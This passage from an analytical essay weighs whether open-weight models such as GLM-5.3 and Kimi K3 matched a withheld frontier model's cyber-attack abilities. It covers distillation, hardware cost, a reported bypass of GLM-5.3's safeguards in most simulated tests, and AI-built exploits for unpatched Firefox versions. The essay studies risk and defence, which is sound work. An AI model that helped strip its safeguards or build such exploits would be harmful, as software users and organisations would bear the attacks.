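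Two results suggest that distillation is not a full explanation. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model that some people believe was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on ten break-in scenarios based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. Copying alone would not produce this result, but GLM-5.1 could still have been distilled, because a student model can surpass its teacher with further training.

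Kimi K3 did well on general tests but could not finish an exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models block most requests for exploits, so a model trained on their outputs would learn little about exploits.

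On this reasoning, withholding Mythos had some effect on rivals, because outsiders could not easily collect its answers and had to develop the same skill themselves. Z.ai did so in a few months through post-training. Blocking distillation can slow a competitor that depends on it, but it does little to slow one with a strong base model and enough computing power for post-training.

### What still limits misuse

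To run GLM-5.3, a criminal would need hardware that few people have at home. Sivesind puts GLM-5.2, which has the same base, at 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 744 gigabytes and need ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at only 320 billion, which would fill four. Both figures are far below the two-trillion-parameter line in China's draft catalogue, so a size limit set there would not cover the open-weight model that came closest to Mythos.

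Hardware is less of a barrier for people willing to rent it. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 but got less far. Renting exposes a criminal to the host's checks, so a model's size mainly limits who can use it unobserved.

Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. People can remove them, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 percent of their simulated tests.

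Skill is a more lasting limit, because an exploit is only one part of a crime. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, find something valuable in the files and turn it into money without getting caught.

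If Kimi K3 takes over a simulated network in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Inside a real company that monitors its network, though, the failed attempts would probably alert somebody before one succeeded.

Security specialists disagree about how much criminals would gain from better exploits. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most attackers do not need undiscovered flaws, because many organisations have not fixed flaws that have been public for years. In mid-September, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of new flaws. Saxe thinks in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the greater danger is ordinary crime, because a gang running a model on private machines could direct teams of agents through every stage of a break-in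 with no provider to stop it.

These views are compatible. Agents could do great harm by attacking thousands of badly maintained networks through old flaws, without writing any new exploits. If so, most criminals did not need the ability that Anthropic withheld, and in June GLM-5.2 had already provided much of what they could use.

### Whether 143 days were enough

Organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but repairing them was slower. Maintainers would have had to fix about 70 a day to repair 10,000 in the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and many of the flaws were in programs run by volunteers. The American order on foreign access also interrupted some of this work in June.

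Security fixes protect users only once they reach them, and until then they can help attackers. An open-source project such as Firefox publishes code changes some time before the next version arrives on people's computers. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the programmers fixed and work out how to attack machines still running the old version.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between publishing a fix and installing it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from patches that had not yet reached users. More than 200 million people use the browser, and it was one of the first programs that Anthropic had checked with Mythos. A longer head start for defenders would not remove this danger, because attackers could use each new patch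 to build an exploit before users install it. Shortening the delay would help more.

New flaws were still being disclosed in large numbers in the autumn. So many critical ones became public in October, including some in the widely used programming platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. The October disclosures also mean that defenders were still finding and fixing serious flaws two months after attackers could download a model of similar ability, so the interval before its release gave them time to make a valuable start but not to finish.

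The disaster some people had feared had not happened by the end of October. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert concluded that even releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no fundamental change. By 30 October Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and turbulent period ahead.

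Two months without a catastrophe are limited evidence, because victims often discover break-ins late and may not report them. They are even weaker evidence about what would have happened if criminals had been able to download Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent almost five months repairing the most dangerous flaws they could find, and those repairs would not have been in place in the spring.
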